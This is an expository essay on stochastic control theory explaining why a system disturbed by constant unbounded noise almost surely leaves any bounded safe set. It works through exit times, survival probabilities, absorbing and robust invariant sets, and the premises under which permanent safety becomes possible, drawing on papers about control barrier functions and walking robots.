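# Why systems under persistent unbounded noise eventually leave any bounded safe set

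## Noise, safe sets and the claim that failure is certain

Engineers usually call a control system safe if its state stays within an acceptable set. For example, a walking robot keeps its trunk near upright, and a reactor keeps its temperature between two limits. Random disturbances can push the state out of this set. Many models of these disturbances, including the Gaussian (bell-curve) model, make large disturbances rare but set no limit on their size. Control theorists commonly hold that under such noise a system will eventually leave any bounded safe set with probability one, whatever the controller. The claim holds under certain premises, which authors often leave unstated, and it does not indicate how long the system will stay in the set.

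### States, controllers and exit times

The systems considered here move in discrete steps, t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. At each step the system has a state x(t), a number or list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes everything about its present condition that matters for its future. The next state depends on the present one, on an input u(t) such as a motor torque, and on a random disturbance, or noise, w(t). A controller, also called a policy, is a rule that picks the input from the state. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) calls a system with a controller a closed-loop system. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) defines policies more broadly, allowing them to use the whole history of states and inputs and to pick inputs at random. Every policy must choose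 u(t) before w(t) occurs.

The safe set is the set of states in which the system counts as safe. It is bounded if it fits inside some ball of finite size. A one-dimensional example makes this concrete:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t)

Here w(t) is a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), drawn independently at every step, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 5. Without noise the state would halve at each step and approach zero, so the system is stable. From x = 0, the state leaves the safe set at the next step only if the noise exceeds 5 in absolute value, which has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. From the edge, x = 5, the next state is 2.5 on average, so the state leaves if the noise exceeds 2.5, which has a probability of about 1 in 160. A controller may add an input u(t), making the next state 0.5·x(t) + u(t) + w(t). Choosing u(t) = −0.5·x(t) cancels the remaining effect of past noise,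 so the next state is w(t).

The exit time is the first step at which the state lies outside the safe set; if that never happens, the exit time is infinite. The survival probability at step N is the probability that the exit time is later than N. The hazard h(t) is the probability of leaving at step t, given that the system has stayed inside until then. To survive N steps a system that starts inside has to get through each of them in turn, so

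survival probability at N = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(N)).

This product can only fall or stay level as N grows, so it converges to a limit, the infinite-horizon survival probability. The horizon is the number of steps over which the system must stay safe. Cordiano and colleagues reach the same limit by calculating the probability of failure. They add to the state a marker that equals 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step. The marker's expected value at step t is the probability that the system first fails at step t. Since a run can have only one first failure, these probabilities add up over all steps to the probability of ever failing. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the infinite-horizon survival probability.

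An event happens almost surely if its probability is one, which is slightly weaker than saying that nothing else could happen. In the example, a run would never leave the safe set if every noise value lay between −2.5 and 2.5, because each step halves a state of size at most 5 and then adds noise of size at most 2.5. Such a run is conceivable, but its probability is zero. A single noise value lands in that range with probability 98.8%, and the chance that N in a row do so is 0.988 to the power N, which goes to zero as N grows. The system leaves almost surely because all the runs that stay in the safe set forever, taken together, have probability zero.

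### Three kinds of safety statement

A description of a system as "99.9999% safe" is ambiguous. The figure may be the probability, at each step, that the next state will be safe given that the current one is, or the probability that the system stays safe for N steps, or forever. Control theorists call a requirement on the next step alone an individual, or stagewise, chance constraint, as Cordiano and colleagues explain, and a requirement on the entire path, finite or infinite, a joint chance constraint. For the infinite case, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use the term "∞-step safe" to mean that the state lies in the safe set at every step with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk.

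Suppose the hazard is exactly one in a million at every step, a realistic order of magnitude for the example, where the controller that cancels old shocks leaves a hazard of 0.57 in a million. Suppose also that the controller runs at 100 steps per second, as in a pendulum example from Steinhardt and Tedrake (2011). *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* bounds the probability that this pendulum tips more than 30 degrees from upright within an hour, or 360,000 steps. The probability of surviving a given number of steps is 0.999999 raised to that number.

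| Length of run | Steps | Probability of staying safe throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 99.9999% |
| One minute | 6,000 | 99.4% |
| One hour | 360,000 | 69.8% |
| One day | 8,640,000 | 0.018% |
| Forever | no end | 0 |

So the stagewise statement is true at every step, even though the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The statement about N steps can be true or false depending on N, so a finite-horizon guarantee means little unless you know the number of steps and the length of each.

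*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) turns a one-step risk of at most ε into a guarantee that the system stays inside the certified set for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the bound rests on sampled data and itself holds only with a stated confidence. Designers can also start from an acceptable total risk and work back to a limit for each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a designer who accepts a 1% risk over an hour of 360,000 steps can divide it equally and require a risk below about 3 in 100 million at each step. The equal share shrinks as the horizon grows, and over an infinite horizon no positive equal share is possible.

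If the uncontrolled example keeps running after an exit instead of stopping there, the probability that the state is outside the safe set at any given late step is only about 1.5 in 100,000. Someone who inspected the system occasionally would almost always find it safe, even long after its first exit. This stagewise figure looks even more reassuring than the previous one, but it is no more informative about whether the system will stay in the safe set forever.

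### How the literature states the claim

Authors usually state the claim in passing, to explain why they study finite horizons. In *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) consider a system with additive noise and remark that, if the noise has unbounded support (no finite limit contains all its possible values), the probability of entering any unsafe region over an unbounded horizon is "trivially 1". In *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) write that the probability of remaining in any bounded set for all time is "zero in general", and find this "somewhat non-intuitive". Perhaps the first group calls the result trivial because the argument takes only a few lines, while the second finds it non-intuitive because it conflicts with the everyday sense of a stable system.

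Byl and Tedrake (2008), in *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain*, model a robot walking on ground whose slope changes at random with each footfall. They write that for many noise distributions, including the Gaussian, the robot is "guaranteed" to fall eventually. Steinhardt and Tedrake make a similar claim about a manoeuvre that is only locally stable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones. They write that under Gaussian uncertainty it will "eventually be unstable with probability 1".

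Some papers word the claim more carefully. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) assume independent disturbances that all follow one distribution, and observe that systems exposed to unbounded disturbances exit a bounded set with probability 1 over an infinite horizon. Their intuition is that the tail of the distribution will eventually produce a value large enough to force the system out in a single step. In *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025) say only that permanent safety "does not generally hold" under Gaussian noise, and instead seek a controller that makes the system "K-step safe" with probability 1 − ε.

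*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) seeks the controller that maximises the probability of staying in a bounded safe set under Gaussian noise, over a finite or infinite horizon. If the claim that failure is certain is right, every controller has zero probability of staying in the set over the infinite horizon, so this objective cannot distinguish between controllers.

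### What the claim assumes

The claim is that a system will almost surely leave its safe set, whatever the controller, if the safe set is bounded, fresh and unbounded noise disturbs the state at every step, the noise does not shrink, and the system runs forever. The conclusion can fail if any one of these premises is dropped.

The first condition is that the safe set is bounded, because failure may not be certain without it. For example, a state might follow x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + w(t), start at 10, and count as safe whenever it is zero or above. The noise is still Gaussian and the horizon still infinite, but the steady upward drift carries the state away from zero, and the chance that it ever falls below zero is under one in 400 million. The sentence from Mathiesen and colleagues about "any unsafe region", read literally, would rule this out. Their own set-up avoids the problem because it places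 the safe set inside a compact (closed and bounded) region, but the sentence omits that condition when quoted alone.

It also matters that the noise is drawn afresh at every step. Suppose instead that a single Gaussian value is drawn at the start and the system receives that same value at every step. The running example, started at zero, then approaches twice that value. It stays safe forever if the value is no larger than 2.5 in size, which has a probability of 98.8%. A constant unknown offset like this, perhaps from a badly calibrated sensor, is a source of uncertainty, but it gives the system only one chance to fail rather than a new one at every step.

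For failure to be certain, the noise has to be unbounded, or at least strong enough to push the state out of the safe set. If a physical limit clipped every disturbance in the example at ±2.5, no sequence of disturbances could do this. Wu and colleagues prove that when disturbances are bounded, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. Whether failure is certain under bounded noise therefore depends on the system. Byl and Tedrake cut off the extreme slopes in their numerical models, which makes the noise bounded, but they also assume that some sequence of permitted slopes leads from every state to a fall, so their walkers still fall with probability one.

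Cordiano and colleagues show that a system can have a high probability of staying safe forever under unbounded noise if the noise fades. If some policy makes the expected squared size of the state fall geometrically, and the safe set surrounds the origin, then the probability of ever leaving the set is at most a constant times the squared size of the starting state. Starting close enough to the origin therefore brings the risk below any positive threshold. This can happen when the noise multiplies the state, and so vanishes at the origin, or when the variance of additive noise decays over time. In both cases a disturbance of any size remains possible at every step away from the origin, but the chance of one large enough to push the state out of the safe set dies away.

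The last premise, endless operation, is the least realistic, because no machine runs forever. For a mission of known length, the relevant number is the probability that the system stays in the safe set until the mission ends, which may be very high.

### Certainty without a date

A system that eventually fails with probability one may fail soon or much later. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames give an example in which failure comes quickly. The controller sets the next state directly, standard Gaussian noise shifts it, and the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. Even with the best input, which is zero, the system has at least a 30% chance of failing at each step. It stays safe for ten steps about 2% of the time.

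Byl and Tedrake model walkers that eventually fall with probability one, though the average time before a fall varies widely. One is a rimless wheel, eight spokes around a central mass, that rolls downhill over ground with an average slope of 8 degrees. When the slope varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel takes 643,600 steps on average before it fails. On smoother ground the computed average rises to around 10^14 steps, where it reaches the limit of the software's numerical precision. They also simulate a passive two-legged walker on slopes that vary by half a degree. It lasts 180,000 steps on average with one choice of masses and leg proportions, and about 20 with another. At one step per second, the wheel's averages are about a week and three million years, and the two-legged walker's are about two days and 20 seconds. Byl and Tedrake call such systems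 "metastable", a term from physics, because "stable" would be false and "unstable" misleading.

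## Why constant unbounded noise defeats every controller

Failure is certain whenever the hazard stays above a fixed positive level. Suppose that, from every state in the safe set, the probability of leaving at the next step is at least some number q greater than zero. The hazard at step t averages these probabilities over the states that a surviving run may have reached, so it too is at least q. Every factor 1 − h(t) in the product for the survival probability is then at most 1 − q, which gives

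survival probability at step n ≤ (1 − q)^n.

Since 1 − q is less than 1, the right-hand side tends to zero as n grows. A run that stays safe forever must survive the first n steps for every n, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

Mathematicians call such a bound uniform because a single q works for the whole safe set. A positive chance of exit from each safe state would not be enough, because those chances could get arbitrarily close to zero near a particular state, as they do when the noise fades at the origin. In the running example without control, with limits at ±5, exit is least likely from x = 0, where its probability is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so we can use that value as q for every safe state. This q alone implies that the survival probability is below 1% after about 8 million steps, or 22 hours at 100 steps per second.

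### What the controller can choose

To show that every controller fails, the same q must hold for all of them. In a one-dimensional system, let the next state be f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), where f is any function and w(t) is Gaussian noise. The controller picks u(t) before the noise occurs, so it sets the mean of the next state. The next state then follows a bell curve around that mean, and the controller cannot change the curve's width.

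If the safe set runs from −L to L, the best place for the mean is zero. Suppose the controller moves it slightly to the right. A strip of the bell curve now sticks out beyond L, and a strip of equal width from the far left tail enters the interval at −L. The strip that enters lies further from the peak than the strip that leaves, so it carries less probability, and the chance of staying safe has gone down. Every choice of input therefore leaves a chance of exit of at least

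q = probability that |w(t)| > L.

In higher dimensions, Anderson's inequality plays the same role. It applies when the safe set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and symmetric about the origin, and the noise density is symmetric with a single peak, as for a zero-mean Gaussian. Moving the mean towards the origin then never lowers the probability of landing in the set, so the origin is the best place for the mean. For a disc of radius 5 in the plane, with standard Gaussian noise in each coordinate, the chance of exit at each step is at least 3.7 in a million, more than six times the figure for the interval.

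The same argument covers bounded safe sets of any shape. Every bounded set fits inside some ball, and leaving the ball means leaving the set, so the q for the ball is also valid for the set. The noise doesn't have to act in every coordinate. For any direction in which it does act, a bounded safe set lies between two parallel planes perpendicular to that direction, and the one-dimensional argument gives a positive chance of crossing one of them.

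The argument holds however the controller chooses its input. The controller may remember the whole past, choose at random, change its rule over time, know the dynamics exactly and apply unlimited force, as long as it chooses before the current disturbance is known. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, state this condition formally. In their setup, the input may depend on all the randomness so far, but the present disturbance becomes known only at the next step. They write that almost-sure safety is then unattainable for general unbounded noise, and instead look for policies that limit the probability of exit within N steps.

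A controller that receives only noisy measurements cannot do any better. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) studies this case with independent Gaussian measurement noise and disturbances. Such measurements contain no information about the coming disturbance, so the same q applies. The paper's guarantee covers a finite horizon.

Whether unbounded noise makes permanent safety impossible depends on how the noise enters the system. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) write the next state as a general function of state, input and disturbance, and call permanent safety impossible whenever the disturbance has unbounded support. That claim is too broad. If the next state were u(t) + sin(w(t)), Gaussian noise could shift it by at most 1, and a controller that always chose u(t) = 0 would keep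 it within ±5 forever. Their definition also allows the safe set to be unbounded. They cite the 2023 remark by Cosner and colleagues, which concerns a bounded set and noise added directly to the state, where the claim is correct. Teuwen and colleagues avoid the problem by making an exception for disturbances whose effect on the next state stays within a compact set.

### How long the best controller lasts

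In the running example, the controller u(t) = −0.5·x(t) keeps the mean of the next state at zero, the best possible value, at every step. Its hazard is always exactly q, so its probability of surviving n steps is exactly (1 − q)^n and its mean exit time is 1/q steps. No other policy has a longer mean exit time, because the mean exit time is the sum of the survival probabilities at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and no policy's survival probability at step n can exceed (1 − q)^n.

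The table covers safe limits of five, six and seven standard deviations of the noise, at 100 steps per second. The last column shows the longest time any controller could keep the system within the limits with 99% probability.

| Safe limit | Chance of exit per step (q) | Mean time to exit | Longest run with 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 standard deviations | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 hours | 2.9 minutes |
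| ±6 standard deviations | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 59 days | 14 hours |
| ±7 standard deviations | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 124 years | 15 months |

Widening the limits by 40%, from five to seven standard deviations, multiplies the mean time to exit by more than 200,000. This is because the density of a Gaussian at L standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−L²/2), so each further standard deviation reduces the chance of exit by a larger factor than the last. The times assume an independent draw every hundredth of a second. If the real disturbance changes more slowly, counting every control step as a new chance to fail underestimates the time to exit.

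The last column also shows a limit on what a designer can promise. To keep the total risk over H steps at or below ε, Mestres and colleagues require a risk of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H) at each step. This maximum shrinks toward zero as H grows, but no controller can bring its risk per step below q, so the requirement can't be met beyond some horizon.

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) calculates how much room to leave for the noise. It compares the noisy system with a noise-free copy and shrinks the safe set by a buffer. If the copy stays inside the smaller set, the noisy system stays inside the full set with the required probability. The buffer grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps. For the controller that cancels past noise, at 100 steps per second and a total risk of 1%, the formula gives a buffer of 6.0 standard deviations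 for an hour and 7.4 for a year, somewhat more than the exact calculation requires. Longer horizons therefore need very little extra room, but the buffer grows without limit, so every bounded set eventually becomes too small.

### Noise that takes more than one step to arrive

Many safety limits apply to a quantity that the noise reaches only indirectly. A vehicle may have to keep its position within a lane while gusts act on its velocity. With position p and velocity v, and one step as the unit of time, a simple model is

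p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Suppose the system is safe while |p| ≤ 5, whatever its velocity. This safe set is unbounded because v can take any value, so the earlier argument does not cover it. (If velocity were also limited, the set would be bounded, and a single gust could push the velocity past its limit at the next step.) From p = 0 and v = 0, the next position is certain to be zero, so the chance of leaving at the next step is zero and no positive q exists for single steps.

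Two steps ahead, however, the position is

p(t+2) = p(t) + 2·v(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The next input, u(t+1), comes too late to affect p(t+2). The controller can again choose only the mean of a Gaussian, so p(t+2) lies outside the limits with probability at least q, where q is the probability that |w(t)| exceeds 5. Dividing the run into two-step blocks gives a survival probability of at most (1 − q)^⌊n/2⌋, where ⌊n/2⌋ means n/2 rounded down.

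Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, prove the general version. A Markov process is one whose future depends on its past only through its present state, as happens when a fixed controller responds to the current state and the noise is independent from step to step. Let ρ be the highest probability of surviving m steps that any starting state can offer (strictly, the least upper bound of those probabilities), and let m be the smallest number of steps for which ρ is below 1. If such an m exists, then

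survival probability at step n ≤ ρ^⌊n/m⌋,

and the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every start. The proof cuts the run into blocks of m steps. A run that has not yet failed begins each block at some safe state, and from there it survives the block with probability at most ρ. With m = 1 and ρ = 1 − q this is the original bound.

Their result concerns a process whose controller is already in place, so a claim about all controllers needs a single ρ that holds for every one of them. The vehicle has such a ρ because no choice of inputs changes the spread of p(t+2). Blocks of two steps give a looser bound than necessary here, though. At time t, p(t+1) is already settled, but p(t+2) still depends on a fresh draw of noise. Every position from the second onwards therefore has its own chance of exit, and the survival probability is at most (1 − q)^(n−1). The controller u(t) = −p(t)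 − 2·v(t) achieves this bound exactly because it makes p(t+2) equal to w(t). Apart from the first step, the figures in the table apply to the vehicle unchanged.

A controller can sometimes keep one quantity within its limits even when unbounded noise disturbs another. Suppose an actuator could shift the position directly, so that p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) + u(t), while gusts still disturbed the velocity. The controller measures v(t), which already contains the latest gust, and chooses u(t) = −p(t) − v(t). The position is then zero at every later step, however strong the gusts are. The velocity still makes arbitrarily large excursions, but this safe set does not limit it. When a safe set is unbounded, whether the system can stay inside it depends on whether the controller can act after the noise appears and before it reaches the limited quantity.

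### Noise that the controller can predict

The uniform bound concerns the noise that remains uncertain after the controller has used all its information. If a Gaussian offset is drawn once and then frozen, nothing remains uncertain after the first step. In the running example, if the system starts at x = 0 and the controller applies no input at the first step, the first new state equals the offset, and the controller can read it and cancel it from then on. The system leaves the safe set only if the offset exceeds 5 in size, so it stays safe forever with probability 99.99994%, compared with 98.8% without a controller. The proof fails at the second step because the hazard is then zero, so no positive q exists.

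Correlated noise lies between frozen and fresh noise. Let w(t) = 0.6·w(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.8, which keeps the standard deviation of w(t) at 1. The controller can work out w(t−1) from the states and the last input, predict 60% of it for the coming step, and cancel that part along with 0.5·x(t). The next state is then e(t). A limit of ±5 is 6.25 standard deviations of e(t), so q falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the mean time to exit rises from 4.8 hours to about nine months. Failure remains certain for every controller, because e(t) is unpredictable and does not shrink. As the correlation approaches 1, the fresh part shrinks to zero, and at exactly 1 the noise is frozen. Teuwen and colleagues assume independent noise for simplicity, but failure is also certain without independence if the part of the noise that the past does not determine keeps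 at least some fixed spread.

A controller that measures the disturbance before acting, which engineers call preview, can cancel even unbounded noise. If it has measured w(t) before it sets u(t), it can use u(t) = −0.5·x(t) − w(t) and hold the state at zero forever. Real previews are usually incomplete, as when a sensor on a vehicle detects part of a gust in advance, and the bound then applies to the undetected part of the noise. An incomplete preview can still greatly lengthen the time to exit. If the safe limit is 3.5 standard deviations of the full noise and a preview halves the standard deviation of the undetected part, the limit becomes seven standard deviations of that part, and the longest achievable mean time to exit rises from 21 seconds to 124 years.

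Perfect preview prevents failure only if the controller also has unlimited force. If the input in the running example is limited to 10 in size, a disturbance larger than 17.5 pushes the state out of the safe set even with advance warning, because the old state and the input together can offset at most 12.5. Such a disturbance has positive probability at every step, so eventual failure is again certain. But that probability is below 1 in 10⁶⁷ per step, which is too small to justify redesigning a machine.

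### Certain failure without unbounded noise

Unbounded noise guarantees eventual failure, but bounded noise can too if its range is wide enough. Suppose the noise is uniform between −6 and 6 and the safe limits remain at ±5. Wherever the controller puts the mean, at most 10 of the 12 units of noise range fit inside the safe set. Every controller therefore has at least a one in six chance of failing at each step, and the mean time to exit is at most six steps. If the noise stayed between −4 and 4 instead, cancelling the old state at each step would keep the system safe forever. For noise added to a state that the controller can otherwise set freely, permanent safety is possible only if the noise's range is no wider than the safe set, which rules out Gaussian noise because its range is infinite.

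With a weaker controller, or none, much smaller shocks are enough to drive the state out of the safe set. Consider a state that moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step and counts as safe between −2 and 2. A run starting at zero takes at least three steps to leave, but from every safe state the chance of leaving within three steps is at least one in four. In Tkachev and Abate's terms, m is 3 and ρ is 3/4, so the probability of staying safe for n steps is at most 0.75^⌊n/3⌋. Similarly, Byl and Tedrake's walkers on slopes of limited steepness fail because of an unlucky sequence of shocks rather than a single extreme one.

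A system can also leave its safe set because of something outside the ordinary noise. Tkachev and Abate begin with a process that has a positive probability of staying in its safe set forever. They then alter it so that at each step, with a small probability δ, the next state comes from a different distribution, which puts some probability outside the safe set. Reducing δ brings the two models' one-step predictions as close together as one likes. But for any positive δ, every safe state in the altered model has at least a fixed positive chance of exit, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every start. In the original model, that probability is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1 from some starting states. They add that a model fitted only to measurements can always be altered negligibly so that no subset of the safe set holds the system forever.

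This sensitivity also affects the times in the table. The system with limits at seven standard deviations has a mean time to exit of 124 years. Adding a fault that occurs once in a billion steps on average and always pushes the state outside the limits reduces that mean to about 115 days. A month of records at 100 steps per second would have a 77% chance of containing no such fault, so an engineer who fitted a Gaussian to those records would probably see no sign of it.

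## When a safe set can hold a noisy system forever

A noisy system can stay safe forever if its safe set contains an absorbing subset, which is a non-empty set of states that the system, once inside, stays in with probability one. Tkachev and Abate prove that, under certain conditions, if the safe set has no absorbing subset, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state. Gaussian noise of constant strength, added to the state, can carry the state out of any bounded set in a single step, so no bounded set has an absorbing subset. The claim that failure is certain is therefore a special case of this theorem.

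The theorem has three conditions. The safe set must be compact (closed and bounded). The transition law, which gives the distribution of the next state for each present state, must not change with time. It must also be weakly continuous, meaning roughly that neighbouring states have nearly the same distribution of next states. Weak continuity holds whenever the next state is a continuous function of the present state and the noise, as in all the examples so far.

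### Finding an absorbing subset

The proof looks for an absorbing subset by discarding states in rounds. The first round discards every safe state from which the system might leave the safe set at the next step. Each later round discards every remaining state from which the system might next leave the set that the previous round kept. After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which the system stays in the safe set for n steps with probability one.

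If no states remain after some number of rounds, then no starting state is certain to stay safe for that many steps. The safe set is compact and the law is weakly continuous, so some starting state attains the highest probability of staying safe for that many steps, and this probability is therefore below 1. The probability of staying safe forever is then zero, by the block argument of the previous section. If instead some states remain after every round, the remaining sets are compact and each lies inside the one before, so they have at least one state in common. The states common to all of them form an absorbing subset.

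Without control, the running system is x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t), with safe limits at ±5. Suppose its noise is a truncated Gaussian, where any value larger than 2.6 in size is redrawn. A state survives the first round if 0.5·|x| + 2.6 is at most 5, which means |x| ≤ 4.8. The next three rounds keep |x| ≤ 4.4, 3.6 and 2.0, and the fifth keeps nothing. The system therefore has a positive chance of leaving within five steps from every starting state, and it eventually leaves with probability one. If the cut-off is 2.5 instead, the first round discards nothing, so the whole safe set is absorbing.

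### Why the best start offers either 0 or 1

Different starting states can have different probabilities of staying safe forever, but under the theorem's conditions the highest of these probabilities is always 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues prove this by an averaging argument. Suppose the highest probability, p, is positive, and consider a starting state that attains it. Its probability of staying safe forever is the average of that probability over all possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. No value in this average exceeds p, yet the average equals p, so almost every possible next state must be safe and also have probability p. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so with probability 1 the run stays forever among states that have probability p. All of these states are safe, so p is 1.

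Tkachev and Abate reach a similar result without assuming that any starting state attains the highest survival probability. The survival probabilities are the largest solution of the averaging equation just described with values no greater than 1. If their upper limit were 0.8, dividing them all by 0.8 would give a larger solution with values still no greater than 1, which is impossible. Without the assumption, the survival probability may approach 1 but not reach it from any starting state.

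Therefore, if a system has, say, a 90% chance of staying in a compact safe set forever from one starting state, it has a 100% chance from some other starting state in the set.

### Systems with a controller

The theorem applies to the closed-loop system once the designer has fixed a controller that responds to the current state. A good controller can create an absorbing subset where there was none. In the running example, cancelling the old state at each step raises the largest tolerable cut-off from 2.5 to 5.

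Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, consider the highest probability of staying safe for n steps, over all starting states and policies. They prove that if this is below 1 for some n, the probability of staying safe forever is zero under every policy, including policies that depend on the past or choose actions at random.

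They also show by example that perfect safety over every finite horizon does not guarantee any chance of permanent safety. The state starts at 0, and the controller must avoid state 1. At the first step the controller picks a whole number, and the state jumps to it, then counts down by one at each step. For any finite horizon, the controller can pick a number large enough to avoid state 1 throughout. But every countdown eventually reaches 1, so no policy avoids it forever. The safe set in this example is unbounded, and the controller has infinitely many numbers to choose from.

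### Does it help that real noise is bounded?

Wu and colleagues proved that a system with bounded disturbances has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if it has a robust invariant set. An engineer may object that real disturbances are bounded, so certain failure is merely a by-product of the Gaussian model, but would then need to show that such a set exists. The proof assumes that the next state is a continuous function of the current state and the disturbance, and that the disturbances are independent, identically distributed, and have full support on a compact set. Full support means that disturbances arbitrarily close to any value in the set, however extreme, have a positive probability.

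One direction of the equivalence is immediate, since no allowed disturbance can push a system out of a robust invariant set. For the other direction, the averaging argument gives a closed absorbing subset. If some allowed disturbance could push the system out of this subset, then by continuity so could all sufficiently similar disturbances. These have positive probability because the noise has full support, so the system would leave with positive probability, which contradicts the definition of an absorbing subset. The subset is therefore robust invariant. Robust invariance depends only on which disturbances are possible, so engineers can check it without knowing how likely each one is.

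In the running example without control, an interval from −r to r is robustly invariant if 0.5·r + W ≤ r, where W is the cut-off. The smallest such interval reaches 2W on each side, so it fits inside the safe limits exactly when W is at most 2.5. The table gives approximate mean exit times for a system that starts at x = 0 and runs at 100 steps per second.

| Largest possible disturbance | Mean time to exit |
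|---|---|
| No limit | 11 minutes |
| 3 | one to two days |
| 2.6 | several thousand years |
| 2.5 | never leaves |

With a cut-off of 3, failure is certain and fairly quick even though the noise is bounded. So boundedness alone is not enough to support the objection. The engineer also has to know the bound and show that it is small enough for the safe set to contain a robust invariant set.

The lower rows also show how little the infinite-horizon probability can matter in practice. The probability of staying in the safe set forever is zero with a cut-off of 2.6 and one with a cut-off of 2.5, but no machine runs long enough for the difference to be noticeable. Exit takes so long at 2.6 because the state gets past 5 only after a series of disturbances almost all as large as possible and in the same direction.

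### Certifying permanent safety from samples

Wu and colleagues turn their theorem into a two-stage method for certifying systems whose disturbance distribution is unknown. The user must know the dynamics and the compact set of possible disturbances, and have independent samples of the disturbance.

The method first computes a robust invariant set inside the safe set, which requires no samples. It then looks for other starting states from which the system will probably reach the invariant set before leaving the safe set. To find them, it searches for a function h of the state that is zero or negative outside the safe set and grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches the invariant set. Since h has a maximum value H outside the invariant set, a run that starts where h is at least β, and for which the growth condition holds at every step, reaches the invariant set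 within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1 steps.

The method requires h to grow only under the sampled disturbances, because requiring growth under every possible disturbance would often rule out all starts outside the invariant set. With enough samples, there is high confidence that the condition holds at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. For a polynomial of degree four in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, the formula gives about 1,530 samples for a risk ε of 3% at 99.9% confidence. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least (1 − ε)^K, where K counts only the steps before the system reaches the invariant set, since it runs no further risk once inside.

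In one of the paper's examples, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies the distance r from the centre by the absolute value of 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)·d, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. At d = 1 the factor is 0.9 + r², so the largest robust invariant set is the region where r² ≤ 0.1, a tenth of the disc's area. But d has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so values near 1, about 14 standard deviations out, practically never occur. The method takes this into account, and it certified a positive lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever for 87% of the disc. From a start at distance 0.45, outside the invariant set, it guaranteed at least a 94% chance of staying safe forever. A finite-horizon certificate with the same 3% risk at every step guarantees less than a 5% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

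The bound weakens for starts that need more steps to arrive, from 86% for at most five steps to 63% for at most fifteen. The region certified at 80% or better covered 43% of the disc, averaged over three repetitions of this example. In all nine benchmark systems, the region certified at that level was larger than the invariant set alone, though in a six-dimensional system it covered only 19% of the safe set, compared with 6.5% for the invariant set.

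### Unbounded noise that vanishes at one state

Unbounded noise allows an absorbing subset if it vanishes at some state. Tkachev and Abate study systems in which Gaussian noise multiplies the state, such as

x(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.5·w(t))·x(t),

where w(t) is again standard Gaussian and the safe limits are ±5. At x = 0 the next state is also zero, so the origin on its own is an absorbing subset. From any other state, a large enough disturbance can push the system out in one step. But from x = 0.5, a tenth of the limit, that would take a value of w(t) above 19 or below −21, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁰.

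Whether a run from 0.5 can last forever depends on how fast the state shrinks. The square of the factor 0.5 + 0.5·w(t) averages 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the expected value of x² halves at each step. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. Since |x| is 5 or more when x² is 25 or more, the probability of this at step t is at most 1% divided by 2^t. Adding these bounds over all steps from t = 1 shows that the chance of ever leaving is at most 1%. The true chance is much smaller. Tkachev and Abate allow other powers of |x| in place of the square. The expected fourth power is multiplied by 0.625 at each step, and using it lowers the bound to less than 2 in 10,000.

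Runs that start outside an absorbing subset may still leave the safe set almost surely. Let x(t+1) = σ·w(t)·x(t), where σ sets the strength of the noise. The origin is absorbing for every σ. From any other start, each step adds log|σ·w(t)| to log|x|. If these additions average zero or more, which happens when σ is at least about 1.89, log|x| eventually exceeds any level, so the run leaves almost surely. If they average less than zero, runs that start close enough to zero have a positive chance of staying safe forever. This holds even for σ between 1 and 1.89, where most runs shrink but a few grow so large that the expected value of x² increases at every step.

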